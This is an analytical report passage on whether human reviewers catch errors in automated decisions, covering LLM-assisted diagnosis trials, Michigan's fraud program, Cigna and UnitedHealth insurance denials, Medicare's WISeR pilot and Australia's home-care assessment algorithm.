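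*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, tested 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

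Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent in the other group, a gap that statistical adjustment widened to 14 points. Their preferred diagnosis was right in 76.1 per cent of cases, compared with 90.5 per cent for the other group. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the doctors with faulty advice still got about 62 per cent of the three altered cases right. They may have noticed the errors, or they may not have looked at the advice. The age of ChatGPT-4o, now an old model, hardly matters for this result because the researchers planted the errors themselves.

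Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to reduce automation bias in 72 doctors with AI training. Each doctor assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, but the researchers had planted serious errors in three of them. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, and a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The rating and traffic light were based on the average judgement of three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other group (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

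The trial supports the design view, since the doctors' training and authority were the same and only the screen differed. But the light warns of an error only if the other models detect it. When Yorke ran eight versions of one model, all eight agreed on just over half of the default version's errors. Models from different families may share fewer mistakes, but the doctor would still see a green light for any mistake they shared. In the trial, half of the recommendations were wrong, so the doctors had little chance to get used to false warnings.

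Doctors at work have sometimes resisted wrong advice fairly well. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites an older study of computer readings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases and presumably rejected it in the rest. Ten per cent of cases led to unnecessary drugs.

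*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of PreA, a chatbot that helps patients move from primary care to a specialist. The researchers tried to tell from the doctors' notes which patients had used PreA and did hardly better than chance, so the doctors don't seem to have copied its assessments. But nobody had planted errors, and similar notes don't show how many of the chatbot's mistakes the doctors caught.

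### Hiring, lending and judging teachers

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a much larger experiment on hiring and lending, the one the EDPS cites. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes how 528 people in Italy and Germany first played the part of applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, then received a loan that tripled in value and decided how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train models to predict who would add well and who would repay. The "generic" models used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" models left out both characteristics.

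In one study, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if the applicant they picked had performed well. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 saw a fair model's recommendations and 477 saw a generic model's. The researchers told the generic group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate, but that group followed its model as often as the other group followed the fair one.

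The generic models shifted choices against women and Italians, but the professionals didn't follow either kind of model closely. Even when a recommendation clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time, little better than chance. Most would have earned more by accepting every recommendation, although the researchers had no separate test data and may have overestimated how well the models performed. The professionals rejected much of the advice, but this didn't remove the discrimination. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

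People's existing beliefs seem to affect which advice they reject. In two experiments, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted, and they were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. But in the experiment that varied the teacher's ethnic background, participants followed a prediction of poor performance from either source more readily if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This pattern didn't appear when researchers repeated the exercise with Dutch civil servants soon after the childcare benefits affair, perhaps because the affair had made officials more alert to discrimination. In another experiment, 124 police officers showed no general tendency to follow an algorithm, but they probably trusted it more when it confirmed their own judgement.

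A benefits agency that looked only at averages could miss that a reviewer catches errors more often for some people than for others. An investigator who catches 70 per cent of wrong fraud flags overall might catch 80 per cent for people she finds sympathetic and 40 per cent for people she would suspect even without a flag.

### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer program to identify fraud and impose penalties. The program settled many cases alone, and the agency referred others to an investigator. After sharp criticism, the agency re-examined the fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The final results, in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), allow a rare comparison:

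| Who made the original finding | Findings re-examined | Share reversed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Computer program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The agency reversed about 44,000 findings in total and owed $20.8 million in refunds, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). People often quote a higher error rate of 93 per cent, the headline figure in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), but it comes from a first review of just over 20,000 cases that the computer had handled alone (Associated Press, 2017). The final review covered about twice as many such cases.

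The table contains only findings of fraud, so it leaves out everyone an investigator cleared. The cases the agency referred to investigators may also have been different from the start. The table therefore does not show that investigators removed about half of the errors.

If 85 per cent of the referred cases were also wrong and investigators confirmed every real fraud, the 12,650 findings that survived the review would be 15 per cent of about 84,300 referred cases. Investigators would then have cleared about 61,700 people and caught 86 per cent of the errors. But if only 44 per cent of the referred cases were wrong, investigators could have approved them all without reading any files, and the table would look the same. Neither extreme is likely, but the reversal rates alone can't show what share of the errors investigators caught.

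An interim release, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), lists the reasons for the reversals in 6,872 cases with some staff involvement. In 72 per cent of them, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter and concluded that they had worked in weeks when they claimed benefits. Robodebt's averaging led to the same kind of mistake. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the agency's averaging, but an investigator who followed the agency's method at the time would have seen nothing wrong.

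In another 15 per cent of reversals, the agency got new information by contacting the claimant, and in 7.5 per cent it used information that had arrived after the original decision. Only the 5 per cent with no overpayment at all look like mistakes a careful investigator might have found in the file. So most of these errors came from the agency's method or from missing information, and closer attention would have made little difference.

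A person whose finding was reversed may still have owed money. The agency said that in most cases people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. Where it had averaged wages, it reversed the finding unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and many employers didn't.

### Whether reviewers lose the skill

Reviewers who catch errors at first may get worse at it if software does most of the judging. A 2025 Polish study raised this concern about colonoscopy, in which AI can highlight possible growths on the screen. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, doctors working without AI found a precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before they became used to having AI, and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients.

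Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers had removed it. Their measure was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

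| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that the inexperienced doctors performed about as well after using AI as before. But three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

For the experienced doctors, the estimated odds of finding a polyp were 7 per cent lower after AI than before (confidence interval: 24 per cent lower to 12 per cent higher). In the Polish study, the odds fell by about 27 per cent, so a loss that large is unlikely in the Norwegian group, but a smaller one is possible. The experienced doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose much skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation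 of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported better later performance among doctors who had trained with AI, but they studied only six.

Margaret's assessor might be more at risk of losing her skill than these doctors, who still had to examine the bowel themselves. If she confirms calculated hours for two years, she may forget how to estimate them. The Dutch data protection authority suggests that assessors regularly decide some cases without the algorithm. This would help because the agency could compare those decisions from year to year.

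### Why the results differ

Reviewers do best when they have information the software lacks. Allegheny County's call screeners had the caller's allegation, and clinicians who rejected a wrong heart reading could examine the patient as well as the trace. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the researchers deliberately gave the professionals and the models the same few facts about each applicant, so the professionals could add little except their own preferences. The radiologists likewise worked from the same image as the supposed AI. Many experiments are designed this way because it makes them easier to control, but they probably underestimate how well an assessor who has met the claimant would perform.

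Having the information isn't enough if checking takes too much effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, the study of Allegheny's screeners, cites research in which complex tasks and time pressure increased overreliance, while having to answer to others for decisions reduced it. An assessor can check a date of birth in seconds but may have to visit Margaret again to check her mobility.

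The frequency of errors also matters. In the two trials with language models, the doctors who received faulty advice got it in half of their cases, and 12 of the radiologists' last 40 suggestions were wrong. In the invented agency, 4 per cent of all decisions are wrong. Someone who rarely meets an error has less reason to look for one, so these experiments may make reviewers seem more alert than they would be at work. They may also make reviewers seem less alert, because participants know that no patient will suffer if they miss an error.

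When errors are rare, review can also do more harm than good. Suppose a reviewer corrects 70 per cent of wrong decisions but also wrongly changes 5 per cent of right ones. In 1,000 flagged cases, of which 240 are wrong, she corrects 168 and introduces errors in 38. In 1,000 ordinary cases, of which 40 are wrong, she corrects 28 and introduces errors in 48. Her work leaves flagged claimants much better off on average, but it leaves ordinary claimants worse off unless the mistakes she corrects are more serious than the ones she makes.

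Reviewers could learn to avoid both kinds of mistake if they knew how their decisions turned out. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they had no feedback on their own performance or the AI's, and EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers such data. In Michigan, appeals settled only 4,955 fraud cases, about 7 per cent of the total for the whole period. If nobody appealed an investigator's wrong findings, she had to wait for the agency's review in 2017 to learn of them, and she might have changed jobs by then.

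### What an override rate can show

An override rate mixes the errors that reviewers correct with the good decisions that they spoil:

override rate = (share of results that are wrong × share of those overridden) + (share of results that are right × share of those overridden)

Three imaginary offices could each make 10,000 decisions and have an override rate of exactly 1 per cent, close to the rate in Poland's job centres, with very different consequences for claimants:

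| | Wrong results from the software | Wrong results corrected | Right results spoiled | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Good software, alert reviewers | 100 | 90 | 10 | 20 |
| Bad software, passive reviewers | 2,000 | 100 | 0 | 1,900 |
| Good software, confused reviewers | 100 | 0 | 100 | 200 |

To tell these offices apart, a manager would need to know how often the software is wrong and which results her staff had changed.

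A high override rate does not prove that review is meaningful. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment departed from the models' advice very often and earned no more than colleagues who received no advice. Green cites research in which American judges also regularly depart from risk scores, but typically make worse decisions when they do. A government could require a minimum override rate of, say, 5 per cent as evidence of meaningful review, but reviewers could meet it by changing one decision in twenty at random.

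*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) describes a related problem for courts. Proving that automation bias influenced a reviewer requires knowing what she would have decided without it. The provider's documentation may state how accurate the software should be, but it can't settle what counts as a fair result, and the provider and the organisation using the software may disagree about that. According to the paper, expert testimony is the only workable proof for now.

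### A test in a working benefits office

An agency could test how well its reviewers catch the software's errors by having a second assessor decide a random sample of reviewed cases again, without seeing the software's result or the reviewer's decision. The agency would keep a record of both and compare them with the second assessor's decision. This would show how often the software was wrong, how many of those errors the reviewers corrected, and how many correct results they changed to wrong ones.

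If the invented agency did this for 1,000 flagged cases, it would find about 240 errors by the software. That is enough to estimate a detection rate of 70 per cent to within about 6 points. At 45 minutes a case, the work would take 750 of the agency's 75,000 reviewer hours. An agency that reviewed every decision would need a sample of 6,000 to find as many errors, because only 4 per cent of its cases would contain one.

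Planting errors would be cheaper than having a second assessor decide cases again, but the agency would have to cancel the fictitious decisions before they took effect. Only deciding cases again can reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. In Margaret's case, the second assessment would have to include a new visit on another day.

The agency could also test the design view against the sceptics' view by hiding the software's result from a random half of its reviewers. If those reviewers made fewer mistakes than their colleagues, the agency would know that its screen was making reviewers' judgement worse, and could fix it. If both groups made the same mistakes, a new screen would probably waste money.

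The second assessor can be wrong too, and two competent people may disagree about whether someone needs twelve or fourteen hours. The agency should therefore have two assessors independently re-decide some of the same cases. If the assessors differ on one case in ten, the agency can't count every disagreement with a reviewer as an error she missed.

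## Does a required human signature change refusals?

People who think law is the main limit on human review expect insurers to refuse treatment less often, or with better reasons, when only a clinician may sign the refusal. People who think policy and money are the main limits expect the clinician to sign whatever decision suits the insurer's targets. American health coverage is the best place to test these predictions because many insurers, including all those in Medicare Advantage, already need a qualified professional's decision before refusing treatment on medical grounds.

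### Cigna's batch denials

In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system that the insurer Cigna called PxDx. It checked whether the test or procedure on a claim was one that Cigna would pay for with the diagnosis given. If it wasn't, the claim went to one of the company's doctors, who could refuse a whole batch at once without opening the patients' files. According to company records the reporters obtained, doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

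At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours, compared with 225,000 hours for reviews of 45 minutes. Since 1.2 seconds is an average, the doctors may have read a few of the files, but they can't have read many.

Cigna disputed the report. It said that PxDx was a simple sorting tool that helped it pay faster for common, inexpensive procedures, and that the patients had already had the treatment, so a refusal didn't deny them care. (It could still leave them with the bill.)

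Cigna's defence is most convincing where a rule settles the claim. If a policy never covers a certain blood test for a certain diagnosis, nothing in the file will change the result, and the doctor's signature is a harmless formality. But some patients have a second condition that justifies the test, and she can learn that only by opening the file. Supporters of the legal view can reply that insurance rules in many states already expected a doctor to consider such claims. On that reading, those state rules failed because nobody enforced them, and an inspector with access to the timing records could have spotted the problem quickly.

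### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

After leaving hospital, some patients need weeks of nursing or rehabilitation before they can go home. A tool called nH Predict estimates how long each patient will need this care by comparing them with earlier patients. The company naviHealth uses the tool for patients in skilled nursing facilities. It has managed this kind of care for UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans since 2019 and has been part of UnitedHealth since 2020.

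In 2023, patients and the families of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it used nH Predict in place of doctors to refuse coverage. Former employees told the news outlet STAT that year that naviHealth expected staff to keep stays within 1 per cent of the length nH Predict had predicted. No court has yet ruled on whether any of these claims are true.

One per cent of a predicted 17-day stay is about four hours. An employee who had to meet that target for every patient could hardly allow extra time for an infected wound. If the target applied to her average, she could let one patient stay longer only by sending others home sooner.

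UnitedHealth Group answers that doctors make every refusal. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who may approve care but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 medical directors, who are licensed physicians with eight to twelve weeks of training in the job. The directors look at each patient's clinical information before deciding. The company says nH Predict only helps staff and families plan ahead.

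Both sides could be partly right, because the coordinators choose which cases a doctor sees. If a target led coordinators to refer every patient who stayed longer than the tool predicted, the tool would influence refusals even though a doctor signed each one. UnitedHealth told the court that thousands of employees, both coordinators and medical directors, took part in decisions to issue notices ending coverage. This is consistent with its claim that only doctors refuse coverage, but it means that a rule about the final signature covers a small part of the process.

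Federal law overrode several of the plaintiffs' legal claims, but the judge let the lawsuit continue for breach of contract because UnitedHealth's policy documents had stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide insurance claims. The case therefore depends on who made the decisions. Even if the plaintiffs win, the verdict may not establish how many refusals were medically wrong.

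A magistrate judge's *Order* of 9 March 2026 (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) requires UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs documents about how nH Predict works and whether its developers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth must also produce records on the savings it expected from buying naviHealth, and on the performance reviews, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors back to November 2017. Those records could show whether a target existed. UnitedHealth may withhold the source code, the data and the tool's medical guidelines. The judge left the central question, whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions, for later.

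The order also cites a Senate investigation, which reported that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and the tool. The increase fits the plaintiffs' account, but the earlier rate may have been unusually low because insurers could pause prior authorisation early in the pandemic. UnitedHealth also brought in a new contractor at the same time as the new software.

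The court hasn't yet decided whether the case can proceed as a class action. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request class certification and UnitedHealth until 4 March 2027 to oppose it. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

### Why appeals don't give the error rate

Insurers reverse most of the refusals that people appeal. According to the latest figures, in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests, or 7.7 per cent, up from 6.4 per cent in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of those.

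The share of appealed refusals that are overturned can indicate a tool's overall error rate only if the appealed refusals resemble the rest. Campaigners and plaintiffs often treat it as an error rate anyway. Mondaq's *Medicare's New AI Payment Review Model* describes a lawsuit against a large Medicare Advantage insurer in which the plaintiffs inferred that its tool was highly inaccurate because more than 90 per cent of appealed refusals were overturned.

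Out of every 1,000 refusals in KFF's figures, about 115 led to an appeal. Insurers reversed 93 of these and upheld 22. Nobody contested the other 885. Judging from appeals alone, the share of refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 9 per cent, if all 885 were right, to 98 per cent, if none were.

The appealed refusals were probably weaker than average, since doctors are more likely to appeal when they expect to win. But some people with good cases are too ill to appeal, or don't know they can. A reversal also doesn't always mean the first reviewer made a mistake. As KFF notes, the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later. If that explained half of the reversals, the lowest possible error rate would fall from 9 to under 5 per cent.

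Independent re-review gives a much better estimate of how many refusals are wrong. For a 2022 report, the inspector general of the US health department had experts, including doctors, re-examine a sample of Medicare Advantage refusals from one week in June 2019. They concluded that 13 per cent of the refused prior authorisation requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below 80 per cent, but at the 2024 volume it would still mean more than half a million wrong refusals a year. Insurers already had to have a qualified professional review such refusals in 2019, so the requirement didn't prevent every wrong refusal. The study can't show how many it prevented, because it had no comparable group of refusals without professional review.

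Refusal rates can also mislead because they depend on how many requests an insurer receives. UnitedHealth refused 12.8 per cent of requests in 2024, while its competitor Elevance refused 4.2 per cent. But Elevance received three requests per member and UnitedHealth one, so each refused about 13 requests for every 100 members. An insurer that responded to a signature rule by requiring approval for additional routine treatments could lower its refusal rate while still refusing all the same requests as before.

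### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required prior authorisation. In January 2026 it began a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot started with 13 services, including steroid injections into the spine, nerve stimulator implants and skin substitutes for wounds that don't heal. According to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026), about 207,500 people in those states received these services in 2024.

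Suppose a doctor in Oklahoma wants to give a patient a spinal injection for back pain. She sends the medical records to Humata Health, the technology company that reviews requests there, or to Medicare's regional contractor, which forwards them. Software compares the records with Medicare's coverage rules and can approve the request at once. A clinician with relevant expertise must sign off on any refusal. The *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, gives the company three days to decide, or two if waiting would endanger the patient.

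If the company refuses, the doctor can add evidence and resubmit as often as she likes, and can ask to discuss the case with a reviewer. She can also skip the request and treat the patient, but the company will then examine the claim before Medicare pays. The usual right of appeal applies once Medicare has denied a claim.

#### What the companies earn

Medicare normally pays contractors for the cost of reviewing claims, but under WISeR it pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that sued for the pilot's records, puts that share at up to 20 per cent, according to Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny*. KFF found that Medicare paid an average of $17,200 for a visit involving a stimulator. At 20 per cent, a company would earn $3,440 from a request that never led to a paid claim.

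CMS has tried to discourage companies from refusing requests carelessly. It audits their decisions, lowers the pay of companies that make inaccurate ones and can expel the worst. A careless refusal also costs the company money when the doctor persists, because the company must cover the cost of every resubmission and loses its payment if the patient or doctor wins an appeal.

A refusal can still be profitable when she gives up. The documents that EFF obtained show that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10 per cent, which would leave at least $3,096 of the $3,440. Appeals are also a weak deterrent if they remain as rare as they were in 2022, when people appealed 6.4 per cent of prior authorisation refusals in traditional Medicare and won 28.7 per cent of those appeals. At those rates, a company would lose its payment for fewer than 2 refusals in 100.

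#### Approvals, refusals and delays

The published approval rates are difficult to interpret. *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, a critical newsletter article from HEALTH CARE un-covered that draws on the *Washington Post*, reports that federal and company officials estimated that 62 per cent of requests in Texas succeeded on the first attempt. Crowell & Moring seem to describe 62 and 84 per cent as the results before and after human review, but 84 per cent could instead be the share approved after resubmission.

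If software would have approved 62 of 100 requests and 84 were eventually approved, either the reviewing clinicians or the patients' own doctors could have corrected the other 22. The signature rule made a large difference if the clinicians rejected 22 of the software's 38 proposed refusals. But they may have signed all 38, with 22 of the requests approved only after the patients' doctors resubmitted them.

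Humata's software gives an "immediate yes" in 88 per cent of cases where the clinical data supports approval, its chief executive told KFF Health News, according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*. That figure excludes every case the company thinks it should refuse. By contrast, Virtix Health, which reviews requests in Washington, refused more of them than it approved in the first three months, according to EFF.

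Some doctors described refusals containing errors that a careful reader of the file should have caught. An Oklahoma radiologist told KFF Health News that he had documented four times that a patient had no numbness, yet the refusal cited numbness. In Arizona, a doctor requested a neck injection and received a refusal about the middle of the back. Doctors suspect that the software made up or garbled information, although Humata's chief executive said he hadn't heard of this happening. People misread files too, but any clinician who reviewed these refusals, as the rules require, missed the errors.

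Many requests also took far longer than three days. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies between January and March. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days. CMS asked Virtix about blank or incomplete letters and "denial patterns that raise questions". In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that hospitals had previously completed in about two weeks. The New Jersey contractor took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. The Arizona contractor blamed the short time it had to start up and said its technical problems hadn't affected clinical review.

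A deadline can encourage refusals. Democrats on the Senate Finance Committee (2026) say companies often meet the three-day limit by first denying the request, which forces the patient's doctor to resubmit it. A clinician who is short of time could sign such a refusal in good conscience because the doctor can try again, but the patient has to wait.

HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports a study that compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. From January to June, spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0 per cent from their earlier level, and the other services in the pilot fell by 19.5 per cent. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* adds that use of services outside the pilot didn't change significantly, so the new requirement probably caused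 the fall. The researchers couldn't tell whether patients had lost necessary care or avoided useless procedures. The figures also don't separate refusals from delays, or from cases where doctors stopped requesting approval.

#### The agency's case

CMS argues that some doctors provide expensive treatments that don't help, and that an unnecessary procedure can cause pain, bleeding or infection. It chose services that have published coverage rules and a history of fraud or overuse, excluded emergencies, and left the coverage rules unchanged. A doctor who knows in advance whether Medicare will pay also avoids treating someone and then being refused payment.

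Medicare had good reason to worry about skin substitutes, on which its spending rose from $510 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024. But KFF found that higher prices caused most of that increase, and CMS addressed those separately by fixing the payment rate. Most people affected by the WISeR pilot need treatment for pain, and spending on the services it covers other than skin substitutes had barely grown. For these patients, the case for WISeR depends on whether reviewers can tell useful procedures from useless ones.

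CMS has also acted against its contractors, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026). It threatened to withhold payments from Ohio's contractor, whose portal opened late, and made Virtix submit a corrective plan for missing the deadline. The law firm notes that this action concerned slow decisions, not the AI's accuracy. Regulators can detect late decisions more easily than wrong refusals, because finding a wrong refusal requires someone to reread the file.

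#### The dispute in Congress

In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that the notice announcing WISeR was a rule that CMS should have submitted to Congress. This decision made a repeal vote possible, but on 16 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up the repeal resolution.

The Republican-led House Appropriations Committee also opposed the pilot. On 9 June it had adopted an amendment to a spending bill to bar federal funding for WISeR, as National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026) reports. The bill stalled, and Congress instead passed a temporary funding law, which expires on 11 December and left WISeR running. In mid-November Holland & Knight (2026) expected another short extension into early 2027, by which time Democrats will control both chambers. According to TechTarget,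 CMS still plans to add services and to exempt doctors whose requests it nearly always approves.

### How to test a signature rule

Neither Cigna's 1.2 seconds nor the fall in spinal injections shows what insurers would have refused without a signature requirement. To find out, researchers would need to compare refusals before and after a state introduces such a rule. Health plans that employers fund themselves would be a useful control group, because state rules generally don't apply to them and the same insurers often administer them alongside plans that the rule covers. If refusals improved only in the covered plans, the rule would be a likely cause. But an insurer might apply the new procedure to all its customers, and researchers would then need to compare it with insurers in other states.

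Researchers could use computer logs to measure how long each reviewer had the file open. A rise in the typical time from one second to ten minutes would suggest that the signature rule had changed the work, though a file can be open without anyone reading it. They would also need to know how many of the software's proposed refusals clinicians override, but a low override rate alone could mean either that the software is good or that the clinicians are passive.

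To tell whether signed refusals are justified, independent doctors would have to re-examine a random sample of them without knowing which plan or period each came from. They should judge each case twice, first on the records the reviewer had and then on the complete file. If a refusal looks right the first time but wrong the second, that suggests the reviewer was missing paperwork. A phone call might have fixed that, but reading the available records more closely wouldn't have. The doctors should also check some approvals, in case reviewers had started approving everything to avoid having to explain refusals.

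The study wouldn't have to be very large. If 30 per cent of refusals were wrong before the rule and 20 per cent afterwards, with no change in the control group, researchers would need about 620 refusals from each group in each period to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Reading all 2,480 files once, at 45 minutes each, would take 1,860 hours, a little over a year's work for one reviewer.

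Signed refusals under WISeR can't be compared with earlier ones, because the clinician requirement began with the pilot. But CMS already audits the companies' decisions and could publish, for each company, how many signed refusals its auditors found to be wrong, along with review times and override rates. *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reports that Democrats in Congress asked the agency for more data on the pilot in June. If the companies whose clinicians take longer also make fewer wrong refusals, lack of time is probably part of the problem. If slower and faster reviewers are wrong equally often, it would make sense to examine the coverage criteria and the way Medicare pays the companies next.

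## One system, three limits: the Australian home-care assessment algorithm

Since 1 November 2025, Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) has set how much help at home the government will fund for an older person. The assessor who visited that person has to accept the result, even if she thinks it is clinically wrong. By contrast, when an American insurer needs a clinician's signature to refuse treatment, the clinician can decide against the software. Critics of the IAT object to its design, the law behind it and the money available for care, so it is a good case for asking which of these limits has to be removed first.

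### From a home visit to a funding level

Support at Home pays for nursing, personal care, cleaning and other help so that older people can stay out of nursing homes. An assessor from a contracted organisation interviews the older person and enters the answers in the IAT. The assessor can also use any of 11 clinically validated tests, such as those for memory, mobility or continence.

According to documents that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information, an algorithm next works out what the person can do, then how well existing help meets their needs. Finally it allows for "compounding factors", which make someone's care more complicated than that of other people with similar abilities. The result is one of eight funding levels, a place in a more basic support programme, or no ongoing support. At launch the levels ranged from about A$11,000 to A$78,000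 a year. A second algorithm sets the person's priority, which affects how long they wait for the money.

An official called an assessment delegate then makes the formal decision. But the Aged Care Act requires delegates to follow criteria in the Aged Care Rules 2025, and the department interprets section 81-10 of those rules as preventing delegates from choosing a different level of ongoing home support. The delegate therefore signs the decision without exercising any judgement about the level.

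Suppose Margaret lived in Melbourne, and the answers she gave on her good morning put her in level 3. Her assessor might think she needed level 4, which provides about A$7,700 more a year. The assessor could write her a careful support plan, but only within the level 3 budget.

The Australian National Audit Office's page *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes the algorithm as rules-based. That is accurate for the first two layers, which the Aged Care Rules set out, but the third uses regression equations that the rules don't contain. In October 2025 an official wrote in an email that independent experts could still examine the algorithm because it was not a "black box" model. A year later the Commonwealth Ombudsman called the tool a "technological black box". Both descriptions are defensible, because a person could follow the equations but nobody outside the government had received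 them.

### How the override disappeared

Early guidance promised that assessors would be able to override the algorithm. In 2023 the department trialled an early version of the IAT for three months, collected 22,002 assessments, and hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the data. The review mainly considered whether the data were good enough for a system that would run alongside human funding decisions in 2024–25. Taylor Fry thought it prudent to run such a system for a while before using it to set anyone's funding, and understood that further testing would help determine how much of the final say a person would keep. The review's scope did not include whether the system could replace the human decision-maker.

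The government reportedly decided to remove the override before it published the 2024–25 budget in May 2024, yet a guide from May 2025 still allowed overrides. The most likely explanation is that the instructions to assessors changed much later than the policy, because the new Act and rules took effect only on 1 November 2025.

The emails support this explanation. Officials were settling "dot points on override" on 14 October 2025, and on 19 October one of them thought some draft instructions "still run into the authority issue". The restriction on overrides was among the changes in version 8.1 of the assessment manual. The department released that version on 31 October, so assessment organisations got it the day before the launch.

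Officials may not have understood the legal position from the start. The department told the organisations that its update rested on "clear legal guidance". But the Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, later concluded that the department had misunderstood important parts of its own legal framework and perhaps still did, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*.

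Assessors could still override the result to recommend residential care or certain short-term help, such as the end-of-life pathway. The software also kept its override function, which prompted them for a reason. Under the manual, assessors were not to use it to move someone between levels, such as from level 3 to level 4. The department planned to monitor overrides and raise any improper ones with the organisations under their contracts. The software thus still had a function for discretion that the law had removed, whereas in Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework the law required discretion that the software didn't provide.

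The department expected resistance and prepared answers, including one for staff who ask how anyone can know the algorithm will get the outcome right without clinical judgement. That answer cites the 22,000 assessments and points out that assessors still use their judgement when they fill in the tool.

That answer is weak, partly because fewer than 3 per cent of the people in the trial completed the tests for urinary incontinence, faecal incontinence or depression, which is under 660 people for each test. Taylor Fry thought that most of the others probably didn't meet the criteria for taking them. Assessors also made very little use of the memory tests until the department reminded them halfway through. This doesn't prove that the algorithm treats people with dementia or incontinence badly. But the trial collected answers about people's needs, and those answers can't show whether the resulting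 level pays for enough care, however many there are.

### Corrections and reviews after the decision

The department offered two remedies instead of an override. A delegate who found an error in an assessment could request a correction within 42 days. An older person who disagreed with the level could ask in writing for a review within 28 days of receiving the decision.

In the programme's first 12 weeks, to 23 January 2026, the department received 414 requests for review, about 35 a week, and resolved two. Some delay is normal when a new law starts, but it can leave people waiting for more help with tasks such as washing.

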